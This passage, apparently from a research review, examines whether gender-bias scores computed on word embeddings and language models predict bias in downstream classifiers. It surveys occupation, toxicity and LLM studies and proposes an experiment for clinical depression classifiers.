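Compression explained only about 5% of the variation in this measure. Discarding biographies until women and men were equally common in each occupation more than halved the bias but left most of the gender information in the vectors. When Orgad and colleagues froze the network and retrained its last layer on the original biographies, most of the bias returned, and compression then explained 30% of the variation. A probe may therefore be more useful for identifying bias that could appear if someone reuses a model than for predicting the bias of its current classifier.

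In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed, Panda and colleagues changed RoBERTa's gender associations before training it to predict occupations from biographies. This barely affected the classifier's bias. The classifier remained about 1.3 times as likely to correctly identify a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she", no matter how strongly they had debiased RoBERTa.

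Without any intervention, the classifier tended to disadvantage women less in occupations that RoBERTa associated with women, with a correlation of 0.43. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this to stereotypes that appear in both RoBERTa's original training text and the biographies. In their regression, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's recall to men's. A large change in RoBERTa's association between the occupation and women went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

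Their experiment on toxic comments shows when the original model does matter. They deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity terms, such as "gay", from the classifier's training data. The pre-trained model's biases still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, compared with 0.09 for a model without pre-training. If the task data contains no evidence about a word, the classifier has to rely on what the embedding associates with it. The neutralised depression classifiers also had no evidence about "he" and "she" in their task data.

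Reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning it can sometimes make the resulting classifier less biased. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports that models trained to reduce bias on one task could keep some of the benefit when trained on another. That procedure retrains the network on labelled examples of the bias, which is different from adjusting its vectors until a word-list score falls.

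### What do newer language models show?

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argue that the negative findings don't extend to large language models adapted with prompts. They tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models on WinoBias, first by having each model continue a sentence to show whom its pronoun referred to, then by asking whom the pronoun referred to in a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the gender biases in the two formats correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

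A correlation this high is less surprising given that the model and sentences are the same and no training comes in between. A hospital choosing an embedding also needs to know which of several models is fairest, whereas a correlation across occupations only shows which jobs a model treats unequally. Llama 3 8B had the highest average bias of the four models before prompting but the second lowest when the prompt included examples.

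Other recent results also depend on how similar the two measurements are. In *RPAM*, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026) used a model's next-word probabilities to score how strongly it associates 399 words with pleasantness. The scores correlated at 0.73 with the ratings the same model gave when asked about those words. Most of the words had nothing to do with social groups. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports that, for two Gemma models, a score based on the model's internal representations had correlations close to 1 with one measure of its behaviour.

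The link between two measurements of bias tends to disappear when the second is a realistic task. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared short artificial tests of gender and occupation with longer writing tasks, such as bedtime stories, in seven models. The least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models how likely people with certain Chilean surnames were to have attended prestigious schools and universities. Most models strongly associated elite surnames with high status. Gemini 3.6 Flash rated this likelihood 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. But when the models scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, an elite surname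 made almost no difference.

The correlation between association and decision across the eight models was 0.20, and I calculate a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.6 to 0.8.

That range is wide enough to include a strong link. The decision effects were also so small in every model that there was little variation for any score to predict.

Embedding scores may also fail to predict classifier bias because applications usually act on a model's top answer and ignore how close the alternatives were. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six language models built for automated decisions. When asked whether a girl or a boy had written a phrase with no gender cue, one of them gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, yet "girl" was its top answer 89% of the time. In yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, swapping a man for a woman changed only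 1% to 3.5% of the top answers. A small but consistent preference can therefore change most decisions or hardly any, depending on how many cases are close to the threshold, which an embedding score doesn't measure.

### Noisy fairness measurements

A real link can also look weak because the measurements are unreliable. Du and colleagues suggest testing the reliability of the application measures as well as that of the embedding scores. A standard formula shows how much this could matter:

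observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of gap)

Reliability is the share of the variation that isn't noise. If the true correlation were 0.8, and reliability were 0.8 for the embedding score and 0.3 for the recall gap, the observed correlation would be only 0.39. A recall gap based on the 51 positive notes in the Utrecht depression test could easily be that noisy. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Katô and Miyao used the same WinoBias test with both kinds of word list, and the matched lists still reached a correlation of 0.91.

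### Is phenotyping more like coreference or hate speech?

A single word in a clinical note, such as the name of an antidepressant, is sometimes nearly enough to determine the label, but in other notes the label depends on the surrounding text. For example, "denies depression" contains the key word but does not indicate the condition, much as a tweet can contain an insult without being hateful.

The Utrecht classifiers also add up small contributions from hundreds of words, including words for other illnesses. In this way, phenotyping is more like hate-speech detection and occupation prediction than coreference, which depends mostly on two or three vectors.

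Whether an embedding score predicts classifier bias may also depend on the fairness measure. Counterfactual pairs resemble WinoBias because only the gender words change, so a matched embedding score has a reasonable chance of predicting the mismatch ratio, or at least how many more "yes" answers one gender receives. The recall gap between real women and men resembles the hate-speech test because the notes differ in more than gender words, as they did in the Cincinnati study of childhood anxiety. An embedding score can't be expected to predict gaps caused by those other differences.

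### A clinical experiment with matched lists

Katô and Miyao's design would transfer to depression notes fairly directly:

1. Train word2vec and fastText embeddings on hospital notes, leaving out every patient whose notes will be used for the classifier.
2. Use PMI to find the words most typical of notes with and without depression in the classifier's training set. Clinicians then remove sex-specific terms such as "postpartum".
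3. Use the gender words that the counterfactual test will swap as the other two lists.
4. Make about 45 versions of each embedding, from strongly female-leaning to strongly male-leaning depression words, by deleting sentences and by moving vectors.
5. Score every version with the matched lists, with general lists and with the direct-bias score.
6. Train the same classifier on each version several times, using the original notes with balanced labels.
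7. Correlate each score with the signed difference on counterfactual pairs and, separately, with the recall gap between real women and men.

With 45 embeddings, a true correlation of 0.5 would be statistically significant more than 90% of the time. Moving the vectors by the same amount in a direction unrelated to gender would show whether the alteration itself disturbs the classifier. To test Katô and Miyao's hypothesis, researchers could repeat the experiment for one condition that a single drug name usually identifies and another that requires reading the whole note.

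The last step should be to score unaltered embeddings, such as BioWordVec and the Google News vectors, and check whether the relationship found in the 45 versions also predicts the behaviour of classifiers built on these unaltered embeddings. A hospital would use the score on embeddings like these.

None of the clinical experiments by the Utrecht group, the *Hurtful Words* team, Chen and colleagues or the Technion group has this design.

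### Drop the scores or match them to the task?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers not to rely on WEAT to measure bias in a model, though they consider it a good tool for studying bias in human texts. Part of their reasoning is that before using an embedding score as a predictor, a developer must find a combination of word list, algorithm and task for which it works, which may take as much work as testing the application. Schröder and colleagues argue against using the direct-bias score at all because they see no advantage in it over other measures.

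Embedding scores may still be worth keeping, because their failures have often involved a mismatch between what the score measures and what the application does. Cao and colleagues recommend choosing a measure as close as possible to the application. Orgad and colleagues recommend their probe especially where there is little or no test data. The probe could suit hospitals, which routinely record patients' sex but rarely have notes labelled by diagnosis. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) recommends a few measures that don't use embeddings directly, always together with tests of the application.

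For clinical classifiers, the first position currently has better evidence. Matching has worked best for coreference and generated text, while the tasks most like phenotyping have shown weak links. A hospital would still need a first audit, because even a matched score would have to be checked against labelled notes before it could be trusted. Once checked, the score could save work, for example by flagging a new version of an embedding whose depression words have shifted sharply towards one gender. A low score still wouldn't justify skipping the audit, because a gap remained in coreference when WEAT was zero.
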